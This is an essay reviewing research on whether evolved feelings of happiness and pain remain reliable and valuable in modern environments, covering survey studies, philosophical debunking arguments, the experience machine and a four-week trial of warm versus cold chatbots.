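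The Hadza more closely resemble ancestral foragers. For *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) asked 145 Hadza and 156 Poles four questions about happiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Hadza averaged 5.83 and the Poles about 1.3 points less, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. Older Poles were also less happy than younger ones, but age made no difference among the Hadza. Frackowiak and colleagues suggest that this is because the Hadza respect their elders, but it could also reflect something particular to older generations in Poland.

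The result depends heavily on the choice of Poland for comparison. Researchers had earlier asked people in other industrial countries the same questions, and the averages included 5.68 in a Mexican city, 5.62 in an American sample and 4.02 in a Russian one. The American and Russian averages differ by 1.6 points, but the Hadza and American averages differ by only 0.2. Comparing the Hadza only with the Russians would suggest that modern life greatly reduces happiness, while comparing them only with the Mexicans would suggest that it makes little difference. The Hadza sample was also not random, because the researchers recruited participants through other participants. Two of the four questions also seem to have worked somewhat differently for the Hadza and the Poles.

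### Income and the Easterlin paradox

Within a country, richer people tend to report being more satisfied with their lives, and people in richer countries tend to report more satisfaction than people in poorer ones. But in 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that countries did not seem to become happier as they grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends this claim with data from up to 123 countries. For example, Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew fast, while its average satisfaction stagnated.

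The paradox could arise because people judge their income against that of others. The rich would then be happier than the poor at any one time, but raising everyone's income would leave average happiness unchanged. Getting used to higher incomes would have a similar effect over time. O'Connor also discusses the possibility that growth brings pollution, congestion and distrust that cancel out its benefits. O'Connor favours Easterlin's suggestion that rich countries are happier because of policies such as worker protection and a social safety net, rather than because of their wealth. On this view, the countries that industrialised first were also the first to introduce such policies.

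Much of the dispute is about which data to count. Happiness usally falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, so O'Connor insists on periods of at least ten years, and preferably a full business cycle. O'Connor and Easterlin also exclude 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only after communism collapsed, because their income and happiness were both recovering from a low point. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, a re-analysis by a charity that advises donors, found that the paradox largely disappears if one more country is added to this group, or if the data run to 2020 instead of 2019. Because the result depends on how a single country is classified, it is not strong evidence for either side.

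The two sides also disagree about what would count as a meaningful effect. According to O'Connor, even the largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point out of ten. If that estimate were right, growth would still matter a good deal, because one point is a lot for a national average, and a century of the extra growth would make a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. O'Connor's better reason for doubt is that the separate estimates for richer and poorer countries are both statistically indistinguishable from zero.

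Average life evaluations among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by 0.86 points between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, according to the World Happiness Report (2026), and the drop has caused alarm. Over the same period, young people became happier in 85 of the 136 countries the report covers. Modern technology spread in most of these countries too, so a general effect of novelty can't explain both trends. Particular novelties might still do harm. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, the report finds that heavier users of social media are less satisfied, while those who use the internet to communicate or learn are more satisfied. These are correlations, but the small gains in mood among people paid to leave Facebook also suggest that social media can lower happiness.

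The latest happiness ranking of countries is also evidence against the idea that modern conditions generally make people unhappy. Scientific American lists the top five as Finland, Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica and Sweden. All but Costa Rica, which has a much lower income, are among the richest and most technologically advanced societies in the world. Worldwide, people report positive emotions about twice as often as negative ones.

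### How far people adapt

National averages cannot show whether individuals get used to changes in their lives, because one person's gain may offset another's loss. Studies that interview the same people every year are better suited to measuring this. In 2003 and 2004, the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues published analyses of a German survey that followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years. On average, people became more satisfied around the time they married, then returned to roughly their earlier level within a few years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and only partly recovered, even after they found work again.

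Disability is the best-known case, partly because writers often misreport it. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared people paralysed in accidents with a control group. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the controls, although still above the midpoint of the scale. The study nevertheless became famous as proof that people adapt to almost anything. It questioned people only once, so it could not follow anyone's recovery. Later research that followed people over time found partial adaptation.

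If the benchmark reset completely, as in the simplest version of Rayo and Becker's model, unemployment and disability would have no lasting effect on happiness. The benchmark therefore seems to adjust quickly to some changes and slowly or incompletely to others, so a person's level of happiness gives some evidence of their circumstances. It may be better evidence of job loss than of marriage.

### The savanna theory

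The "savanna theory of happiness" is the most direct attempt to find mismatch in happiness surveys. Li and Kanazawa (2016), in *Country roads, take me home ... to my friends*, propose that people's satisfaction depends partly on what their situation would have meant for their ancestors. Our ancestors lived in groups of perhaps 150 and relied on friends to survive, so crowds and a lack of friends should lower satisfaction today. Li and Kanazawa also believe that general intelligence evolved to deal with new problems, so they expect both effects to be weaker in more intelligent people.

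The study tested this on 15,197 Americans aged 18 to 28, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and took a vocabulary test as a measure of intelligence.

| | Less intelligent | More intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsely populated county | 4.26 | 4.22 |
| Densely populated county | 4.11 | 4.15 |
| Sees or phones friends about twice a week | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Sees or phones friends almost every day | 4.16 | 4.11 |

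As predicted, people in crowded counties were less satisfied, and the gap was smaller among more intelligent people. Less intelligent people were more satisfied if they saw friends more often, but more intelligent people were slightly less satisfied, whereas the theory predicts only that they should benefit less. All these differences are small, and the reversal is about 0.02 points on a five-point scale. Seeing friends had no overall association with satisfaction until Li and Kanazawa adjusted for marriage. Among 193 members of the Hungarian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, those with more friends reported higher well-being. This study measured the number of friends, not how often people saw them, so it is not an exact replication, but its result is hard to reconcile with the theory.

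The result for population density has a different problem. Li and Kanazawa cite an estimate that at most 0.12 people lived on each square kilometre in the Pleistocene. Their "sparsely populated" county has 41, more than 300 times as many, so the study compares two places that are both extremely crowded by ancestral standards. Noise, rents or crime could explain why people in the denser one are slightly less satisfied. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), an analysis of social media posts, also found that people in rural American counties seem more satisfied with their lives than people in urban ones, but less happy. Li and Kanazawa say that their theory applies to any reasonable conception of happiness, so rural people should be happier as well as more satisfied.

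### The same answer from different feelings

All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may use the same number for different feelings. If they choose their answer by placing themselves between the worst and the best life they think possible, two people who imagine different extremes could give the same number even if a measure in fixed units would show that one feels better.

| | Village | City |
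|---|---|---|
| Worst life people think possible | 0 | 0 |
| Best life people think possible | 10 | 12.5 |
| How good people actually feel | 6 | 7.5 |
| Answer on a scale from 0 to 10 | 6 | 6 |

City dwellers might feel better than villagers but grade their lives more strictly because they have seen more of what life can offer. A survey would then find no difference between the two groups. It would also find none if the city dwellers' feelings had adapted to their surroundings and they really felt no better than the villagers. Prati and Senik call the first possibility rescaling and the second the hedonic treadmill, and accept that researchers cannot distinguish the two from reports of current satisfaction.

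Prati and Senik use people's memories to estimate how their rating scales have changed. A woman might rate her life 6 today, as she did ten years ago, but now say it was a 5 back then. If she remembers how she felt, her scale must have changed, because she now calls the same feeling a 5. If the top of her scale has risen while the bottom has stayed the same, each step now covers 6/5 as much as it did, so today's 6 would be 7.2 on her old scale. If the whole scale has moved up by one point, today's 6 would be 7. Prati and Senik apply this method to American surveys and conclude that well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with income and health, and that the Easterlin paradox therefore disappears.

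Easterlin had already interpreted such memories differently. People may remember their smaller house and lower salary, and judge how satisfied they would be with those things now. The woman would then say 5 even if she had felt as good as she does today. Prati and Senik allow for errors of memory but assume that the average error is the same however long ago the period was. Their correction is more persuasive where the uncorrected answers are hard to believe. For instance, average reported life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion.

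### Averages of ordinal answers

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, average scores could still mislead, because the answers only rank feelings, while an average also depends on the distances between them. Suppose that in one town half the people are "very happy" and half "not too happy", while in another everyone is "pretty happy". If we score "not too happy" as 1, "pretty happy" as 2 and "very happy" as 3, both towns average 2. But the first town is happier on average if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is larger than the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy", and less happy if it is smaller.

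Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem affects almost all research on happiness. The usual statistical models can rank two groups only if feelings vary by exactly the same amount in both. Otherwise, some way of stretching the scale will reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without assumptions about the scale.

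Whether this matters in practice depends on how much stretching is plausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured stretching with their own index, which runs from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step accounts for the whole difference. They used four methods to estimate how about 1,200 British people use rating scales. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later gave their actual height. Average height rose fairly evenly with the ratings, although the top steps were wider than the rest. The four methods gave values between 0.105 and 0.151, so people's use of the scales was close to even.

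Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-analysed 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. About 60% of the results can be reversed if any stretching of the scale is allowed, but only about 20% if the stretching must be of a plausible size. A result is safest when it holds at every point on the scale, as when one group has a larger share of people scoring at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10. The sizes of effects are much less reliable. The finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied is far more secure than any figure for how much less, because estimates of the extra income that would make up for being unemployed can vary tenfold under plausible assumptions.

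These results depend on people sharing roughly the same scale, but they do not show that people do. *A Happy Probability* (2024) notes that international rankings depend on 10 out of 10 meaning the same to a Finn as to an American. This assumption is even harder to justify when one of the groups is the Hadza, many of whom cannot read and seldom have reason to use a seven-point scale.

### Whether the numbers predict what people do

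People's answers to satisfaction questions predict what they do afterwards, which is the best evidence that the answers are meaningful. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years, with about 700,000 observations. People who reported low satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, quit or go to hospital within the next year. The relationship was roughly linear in most cases, so a fall from 7 to 6 raised the chance of leaving by about as much as a fall from 5 to 4.

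In nine of twelve comparisons, this one number predicted behaviour better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education and family. The margin was often very small, but job satisfaction explained 4.4% of the variation in whether British people left their jobs, while the other facts explained 2.0%. The results hold when each person is compared only with themselves at other times, so they don't depend on two people meaning the same thing by a rating of 6.

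This is good evidence that happiness reports are not arbitrary, but it has limits. All three countries are rich. The questions were about particular parts of life, such as housing, so the results don't directly validate answers about life as a whole. Choices can also be a poor guide to pleasure, as when people crave things they no longer enjoy. A rating that predicts whether someone will quit their job may measure how much they want to leave, which can differ from how bad they feel there.

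### Which predictions hold up

The surveys give little support to the idea that modern environments make people unhappy in general. The best evidence for it is that the Hadza report being happier than Poles, but that difference nearly disappears when the Hadza are compared with Americans instead. Modern environments could still harm people in some respects, though average happiness would not show this if medicine and safety did more good in others.

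Satisfaction also still seems connected to people's circumstances. Unemployment lowers it for years, and dissatisfaction with a job or a home makes people more likely to leave. Its connection with income over time is much weaker, and the moving benchmark explains this better than rival accounts do. The moving benchmark also fits the way people get used to marriage, but not the lasting effects of unemployment and disability.

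There are three ways to explain why satisfaction stays flat while a country grows richer, and they have different implications for whether feelings can be trusted. If people's feelings adapt, their level of happiness is a poor guide to their long-term circumstances. If people only rate their lives by a stricter standard, their feelings may track the improvement accurately even though their reports don't show it. If pollution, distrust and other harms cancel out the benefits of growth, both the feelings and the reports may be accurate, because life has not improved overall.

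A good test would move people at random into a very different environment and compare them with those who stayed behind. New Zealand comes close to this by admitting some migrants by lottery. Prati and Senik describe a study by Stillman and colleagues that compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. The migrants' real incomes rose considerably, and they rated their position in life as higher than before they moved, but they did not report greater well-being. Stillman and colleagues concluded that the migrants had begun to use the scale differently. But the migrants may equally have got used to their new lives, which would have produced the same answers.

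## Whether evolutionary origins undermine the value of pleasure and pain

If the migrants to New Zealand got used to being richer, their happiness became a poor guide to their circumstances. A hedonist would not count this as a fault in their happiness, because hedonists think a higher income is worth having only for how it makes people feel. If pleasure is good in itself, it does not have to be a sign of anything else, and a change of environment cannot make it less good.

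For a hedonist, pleasure can still be a poor guide to later pleasure and pain, and a new environment can make it less reliable. But hedonists have no reason to discount a pleasure just because it comes from something our ancestors could not have had.

Will Wilkinson makes a similar point in *The Artificiality of Happiness* (Cato Unbound), without assuming hedonism. Nobody evolved to play tennis or write novels, yet people find both very satisfying. Air-conditioning makes people comfortable whether or not it helps them live longer or have more children. Wilkinson compares this kind of happiness to the physique of a bodybuilder, who uses the body's tendency to grow muscle for his own purposes. On this view, a happy society is good at getting happiness out of human nature, but it may not suit that nature. He suggests that birth rates would be a better measure of how well a society suits our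 evolved nature, and many of the happiest countries have too few births to replace their populations.

These examples show that a satisfaction can be worth having even if its source is new, but not that every new satisfaction is. Heroin also produces pleasure through a system that evolved for something else. We can distinguish tennis from heroin only by looking at their other effects on a person's life.

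### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The hedonist's reply depends on the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Natural selection might explain why people believe this, whether or not it is true. If so, the belief may be open to a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with its truth.

The philosopher Sharon Street gives the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements.

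1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be good and bad.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has some relation to the truth about value or has none.
3. If it has none, most of our judgements about value are probably false.
4. If it has one, it must be that recognising truths about value helped our ancestors to reproduce, which is a poor scientific explanation.

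Therefore, realists cannot give an acceptable account of how selection has affected our values.

As evidence of selection's influence, Street points out that people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies, similar to a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these influence their later judgements but are not themselves judgements. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably judge infanticide differently. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and presents the argument as showing what follows if they are roughly right.

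Street compares forming values under an influence unrelated to what is valuable to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One could object that people have reflected on their values for thousands of years, which is like using a compass. Street replies that people can test a judgement about value only against other judgements about value. If selection has distorted nearly all of them, reflection cannot reliably correct the distortion.

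Realists could say instead that selection favoured people who saw the truth about value. But parents who thought they should care for their children fed and protected them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. Street compares such judgements to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, since both connect a situation with a useful response. By contrast, it is hard to explain why believing that lions were dangerous was useful without mentioning that lions were dangerous.

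Street's own solution is to give up realism. If things are good because we value them, it is no coincidence that selection led us to value good things. People can still make mistakes on this view. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would abandon this judgement after testing it against the rest of his values.

### Street's argument about pain

Pain seems to be the realist's best example of something bad in itself. Street answers with a further dilemma, based on a proposed definition under which a sensation is a pain only if the creature having it unreflectively takes it as a reason to do whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. Taking a sensation this way requires no language or reasoning, so a bear can be in pain.

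If a realist rejects the definition, it must be possible to have a pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it. The realist must also explain why nearly everyone dislikes the sensations of cuts and burns. Selection explains this without assuming that the sensations are bad, so the realist faces the original dilemma again.

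If the realist accepts the definition, a sensation is a pain only because of the sufferer's attitude to it. The pain's badness then depends on an evaluative attitude, which contradicts realism. Street thinks a parallel argument applies to pleasure.

Skarsaune objects in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that Street treats several different states as one. To take a sensation to be bad might mean disliking it, being motivated to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, or believing that it is bad. Beliefs cannot be necessary for pain, because animals without concepts can suffer. Dislike may well be necessary, but realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never claimed that pain would be bad even if nobody disliked it. In Skarsaune's view, realism about pain means only that its badness does not depend on what anyone believes or judges, so a person in agony who judges that the agony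 isn't bad is mistaken.

This is a good defence of the view realists actually hold, though Street could still call that view a form of antirealism. The label matters little to the hedonist's reply, since on both accounts a pain can be bad because of how it feels to the person who has it.

### Skarsaune's reply to the main dilemma

Skarsaune answers the wider argument by considering what follows if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels them, and what follows if not.

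Suppose pleasure is good. Selection made our ancestors enjoy nutritious food, sex, status and seeing their children do well, and people came to value these things because they enjoyed them. These things are then good at least to the extent that they are pleasant. Selection therefore gave them value by making them pleasant, although it did not make pleasure itself good. It also caused people to believe that these things were valuable, and Skarsaune calls this match between value and belief a "pre-established harmony".

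Pleasure can also lead people to correct judgments about value in new environments. If people value video games because they enjoy them, they are right that the games have some value, even though our ancestors never played them. They may still be wrong about whether five hours of gaming will leave them better off than a walk would.

If pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then a great many ordinary beliefs are false, such as the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin or that people who love opera have more reason to go than people who hate it. Realism would then imply that many of our beliefs about value are false. Skarsaune does not see this as an objection to realism, because in this case those beliefs would be false.

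Selection may also have shaped values in ways unrelated to pleasure, for example by inclining people to treat outsiders worse. Skarsaune accepts that these influences may be distorting but thinks they are weaker, since many people reject the resulting values, whereas hardly anyone can help believing that starving or breaking an arm is bad.

The reply shows that realists can accept the evolutionary story without absurdity, but it gives no new reason to believe that pleasure is good, because it does not establish which of the two suppositions is true.

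### Universal benevolence and what it leaves out

Other philosophers have tried to debunk some moral beliefs but not others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) defend the principle of universal benevolence, that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They accept that selection explains many moral beliefs, including the belief that we owe more to our relatives. But people who treated strangers' interests as equal to their own would have had fewer descendants, so selection is unlikely to have favoured belief in this principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that people discovered it by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it solved other problems. They conclude that evolution undermines many objections to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise everyone's well-being, but not the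 principle at its core.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) objects that universal benevolence is empty without an account of well-being, because it requires people to count everyone's good equally but does not specify what that good is. Utilitarians usually add that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. Kahane thinks that if selection explains any belief about value, it explains this one. Without that belief, utilitarians are left with only the conditional claim that *if* something is good for people, everyone's share of it matters equally.

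De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if selection explained belief in every theory of well-being, no theory would have an advantage over the others. Kahane compares people who hold these theories to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, then learn that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should not resume their disagreement, because none of them now has any reason to think he is great. Evolutionary explanations may also undermine some theories more than others. The belief that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation is harder to explain by selection, so it might survive when the belief in the value of pleasure does not, which few utilitarians would welcome.

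Utilitarians also cannot use Skarsaune's argument to answer the evolutionary objection, because they would have to assume that pain really is bad. If a firm conviction is enough to justify that assumption, parents can appeal to an equally firm conviction that they owe more to their own children.

Kahane does not conclude that suffering is harmless, because a debunking argument can remove a belief's justification without showing that the belief is false. Kahane thinks most people would rather give up realism and universal benevolence than the belief that pain is bad.

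### Answers to Kahane

De Lazari-Radek and Singer responded in 2014 that the *belief* that pain is bad would not have helped our ancestors, because pain already motivates people to avoid it. Selection would therefore not have favoured the belief. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, replies that the belief could still be a by-product of selection. If people evolved to dislike pain, and this dislike leads them to believe that pain is bad, the belief has the same kind of origin as one that selection favoured directly.

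Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, asks why creatures dislike pain. Street and Kahane seem to assume that injury caused pain from the start, and that selection then favoured animals that hated the feeling. Bramble suggests that animals may instead have always hated pain because it is bad, and that selection favoured those in which injury happened to cause it. Our hatred of pain would then be a response to its badness, and the belief that pain is bad, which is based on that hatred, would have a legitimate origin.

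Bramble also considers the possibility that pain and the hatred of it evolved together. In that case, animals could have evolved to hate any feeling instead of pain. Bramble finds this implausible because pain seems to deserve hatred in a way that other feelings do not. But how pain seems to us is weak evidence about early animals, because a creature that evolved to hate some feeling intensely might well find that the feeling seemed to deserve it. Bramble leaves open how the badness of pain could cause an animal to hate it, which is the part of the account Street would find hardest to accept.

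Jaquet's own solution is to be a realist about morality but not about well-being. Torture would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it, but pain would be bad for people because they dislike it. Selection gave us our likes and dislikes, and we know what they are, so our beliefs about what is good for us are mostly true. Had selection made us want pain, pain would have been good for us. This preserves both parts of utilitarianism, but only for people who accept that well-being depends on attitudes. Hedonists can accept this if they think that pleasure consists in liking something, but not if they think that it is a single kind of sensation that is good whether or not anyone likes it.

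Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that a belief's usefulness to our ancestors counts against it at all. Arithmetic was useful to them, and we are still justified in believing that 7 + 5 = 12. But Crisp recognises that if this argument defends the belief that pleasure is good, it also defends self-interest and special concern for relatives. Crisp now finds self-interest harder to justify than the value of happiness, though for reasons that have more to do with personal identity than with evolution.

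Jaquet's answer is the most promising for a hedonist because it does not depend on speculation about early animals. But none of the answers gives a very good defense of using evolution to undermine some beliefs but not the belief that pleasure is good. Most ways of protecting that belief also protect beliefs that de Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted to undermine, and Jaquet avoids this only by treating well-being differently from morality.

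### A debunked belief and an inaccurate feeling

Whether natural selection undermines the belief that pain is bad is a different question from whether a particular pain is accurate. On theories that allow feelings to be true or false, the pain of a burn is accurate if the skin is damaged, but Street's argument would still apply to the belief that this pain is bad. A migraine may be inaccurate because nothing has injured the head, but nobody concludes from this that migraines aren't bad.

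The two criticisms also need different evidence. To show that the pleasure of a diet drink is inaccurate, and therefore false, one has to know what the pleasure represents and what the drink does. A debunking argument needs only an explanation of why people believe that pleasure is good, and it shows at most that the belief is unsupported.

A changed environment matters only to the criticism of the feeling. Street's argument would have been just as strong 50,000 years ago, when sweetness was still a good sign of scarce calories, so evidence of a mismatch between our feelings and our present environment does not support it.

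### Shooting the messenger

If a migraine is bad even when it is inaccurate, its badness must come from something other than the harm it represents. This is a problem for evaluativists, who think that a pain is unpleasant because it represents bodily damage as bad for the person. *Killing the messenger* (Jacobson, 2013) argues that this view cannot explain why it is rational to get rid of a pain without treating its cause. If pain were only a report of damage, taking a painkiller would be irrational, because it would remove the report without repairing the damage.

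In *Why Take Painkillers?*, the evaluativist Bain (2017) takes this objection seriously. Experiences do not usually have the properties they represent. An experience of a red cube is not itself red or cubic, so an experience that represents damage as bad need not be bad. Believing that one is seriously ill also seems to add nothing to the misfortune of being ill, apart from the worry it causes, whereas the ache of a rotten tooth is a misfortune in addition to the rot.

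One response is that pain is bad only because of its effects. Martínez holds that it is bad because it interferes with people's plans. Bain replies with the case of Stan, who is about to die peacefully and is spending his last minutes watching the sun set over a beach. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone. The pain is brief and does no damage, but it distracts him and he misses the moment when the sun disappears. In another version, a rustle in the bushes distracts him and he misses the same moment. Neither event upsets him. The effects are the same, yet the version with the stone seems slightly worse for him, and the only difference that could explain this is how the pain felt.

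Cutter and Tye favour another view, that unpleasant pain is bad because people want not to have it. Bain objects that, on this view, an intensely unpleasant pain would not be bad in itself for someone who had no desire to be without it. Babies are a more realistic problem, because they may be unable to have desires about their own experiences, but their pain is surely bad for them.

Bain prefers to say that perceiving one's body as being in a bad condition is bad in itself. He argues that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself and consists in perceiving damage as bad for oneself, so perceiving damage in this way must be bad in itself. The argument is valid, but critics who find it incredible that a mere representation could be bad in itself can conclude instead that unpleasantness must be something other than this perception. The argument also does not explain why perceiving harm should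 be bad when believing that one has been harmed is not.

If pain is bad in itself, a pain that falsely signals bodily harm is no less bad for being false. It may be worse overall than an accurate pain of the same intensity, since an accurate pain may prevent further injury. An evaluativist therefore has to judge a pain both by whether it signals harm accurately and by how bad it is to experience. Even if the environment changed so that every pain was a false signal, pains could hurt as much as they do now.

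### Testing the experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine tests whether pleasure is enough without the real achievements and friendships it seems to come from. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students in New Zealand chose reality when given the scenario.

People who refused to enter the experience machine may have had reasons other than a belief that reality is good for them. Weijers found that about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the thought experiment, for example because they worried the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, which concern what is right rather than what is good for the person choosing.

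Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. Participants imagined learning that they had been on an experience machine all along and could now leave. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87% preferred to stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if it was that of a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributed these choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He still defends this explanation, together with risk aversion, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

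The prison version is poor evidence for the bias, because few people want to go to prison, and only 24 people answered it. The Monaco version is better evidence, because if people valued reality as much as their answers to Nozick's thought experiment suggest, more of them should have chosen a real life of luxury. But leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone they knew, and it is not irrational to mind that.

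Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, enjoyed the machine far more, and must now choose one for good. About 55% of participants thought the machine would be better for him. Someone who thinks that pleasure and reality both matter could agree, because the difference in pleasure was so large. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

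Rowland therefore made the two lives equally enjoyable. Of 81 people, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers the study badly flawed because it did not let participants give the hedonist's answer, that the lives were equally good. But if people who thought so had picked at random, about half of them would have chosen the machine. Since only eight people chose it, about 16 would have thought the lives equally good and about 65 would have preferred reality. Most participants also said that reality matters in itself. Their answers could still reflect moral approval, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest, because a real life, unlike a simulated one, can do some good for other people.

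When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The encyclopedia treats this as a different thought experiment, since the pill changes how people feel without deceiving them about the world. The pill is more relevant to whether pleasure has to track anything. Someone who took it would feel wonderful whatever happened, so the feeling would be useless as a signal. About half the participants chose it anyway. They may mind false beliefs about their lives more than feelings that don't fit their circumstances.

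The experiments weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. Status quo bias probably accounts for some of the refusals, but Rowland's result suggests that many people value reality when they lose no pleasure by choosing it. Selection could explain this preference as easily as it explains the belief that pleasure is valuable, because an animal content with imaginary food would starve. A critic who uses evolution to debunk the value of pleasure therefore cannot simply rely on the experience machine to show that something else is valuable.

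### What remains of the argument

For a hedonist, the argument for distrusting feelings is about how well they predict later pleasure and pain. It is strongest where the harm is slow, as with sugar, or where a craving leads people to expect more enjoyment than they get. The hedonist still has to defend the belief that pleasure is good, but a changed environment does not make that harder.

On a desire theory, a feeling is evidence of well-being if it goes along with getting what one wants. The experience machine breaks this link for most people, but not for the minority who want simulated experiences. A smoker's craving shows that the smoker wants a cigarette, so simple versions of the theory count satisfying it as a benefit, but versions that give priority to informed desires, or to desires about one's life as a whole, can treat the craving as misleading. Street's argument has less force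 against a desire theory, provided that the theory makes what is good for people depend on their attitudes.

The argument keeps most of its force on an objective-list theory. If friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, feelings can be signs of these goods and can become unreliable. Someone who watches the same television characters every evening might stop feeling lonely without having made a friend. If pleasure is also on the list, the evening has some value, but the absence of loneliness is a false sign that the person has company. Supporters of such a theory must also explain how they know what belongs on the list. Caring about friends was useful to our ancestors too, so if Street is right, the belief that friendship is good for people regardless of their attitudes is as open to debunking as the same belief about pleasure.

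## Experiments with AI systems that please their users

Television characters can ease loneliness, but a chatbot imitates a friend more closely because it replies, at any hour and usually with sympathy. Until very recently, only people could hold a conversation, and a person might later share food or help in a quarrel. Chatbots therefore put people's feelings about company in a new environment.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) review evidence that the brain's reward system responds to being liked and understood much as it responds to material rewards. They argue that people treat a machine socially if it gives social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and seems to be the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's. Very simple programs can meet these conditions. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the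 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by following a few rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

If people's social feelings misfire with chatbots, users should keep feeling liked, understood or attached while getting little of what companionship normally provides. If chatbots please people only because they are new, the pleasure should fade with use. Trials that last for weeks are the most useful, because a single conversation can't show whether the pleasure lasts.

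### Four weeks with warm and cold chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the researchers varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in these numbers, called a steering vector, that separates friendly replies from impersonal ones. Adding *λ* times this vector while the model runs makes its replies warmer if *λ* is positive and colder if it is negative. The warmest replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims to have had experiences,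 while the coldest were formal and distant. Steering is more complicated than giving the model a written instruction to be friendly, but users can talk a model out of an instruction more easily.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of *λ* from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could access summaries of earlier conversations. The table compares the warm models (*λ* above zero) with the cold ones (*λ* below zero).

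| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm models' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Engagement with the warm models fell by about 0.17 points per session, while engagement with the cold ones rose by about 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from the rise for the cold models.

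By contrast, sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. It rose somewhat faster with warmer models, although the evidence for this difference is borderline. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, and this may explain some of the rise, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. The comparison between warm and cold models avoids this problem because everyone was losing the same task.

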